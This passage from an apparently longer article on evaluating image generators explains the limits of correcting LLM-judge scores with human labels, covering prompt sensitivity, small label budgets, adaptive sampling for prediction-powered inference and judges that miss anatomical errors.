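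A judge's severity can change even when the model stays the same. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the ranking of the judges by severity changed considerably, but rewording the Portuguese rubric had little effect. A correction therefore applies only to one model version, one prompt and one kind of material.

### Where correction stops helping

A simple correction usually works better when there are few human labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) studied this for groups of judges in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. The most flexible correction looks up each combination of the judges' scores in a table and uses the average human label for that combination. Three judges with a 1-to-5 scale can produce 125 combinations, so 100 labels can't cover them all. Across four text benchmarks and five label budgets, simpler ways of combining the judges had lower error in 16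 of 20 cases, and clearly lower error in 11 of those. The table became useful on constructed data where the combinations mattered, once there were enough labels to cover them.

The team also has to decide which images to label without looking at the results so far. If it keeps adding labels for generators with similar scores, the usual confidence intervals may no longer be valid. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan, and it develops a version for rankings that allows the plan to change as results come in.

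Each new generator needs its own human ratings. In *ImagenWorld*, the judge underrated UNO's images and overrated Infinity's, so shifting every score by the same amount could not have corrected both. A team that applies an old correction to a new generator assumes that the judge's errors are the same as they were for earlier generators.

No map can add information that the judge's score doesn't contain. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that multimodal judges did about as well as people at overall ratings but far worse at detecting wrong anatomy. If a judge gives the same artifact score whether a hand has five fingers or six, the best linear map has a slope near zero and gives every image the average human score. Prediction-powered inference would still estimate the average correctly, but almost entirely from the human labels. To find the individual images with six fingers,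 the team needs people or a different detector. The people must also be able to see the fault, because a correction fitted to a panel that mistakes snowboards for skis will carry the same mistake into the judge's scores.
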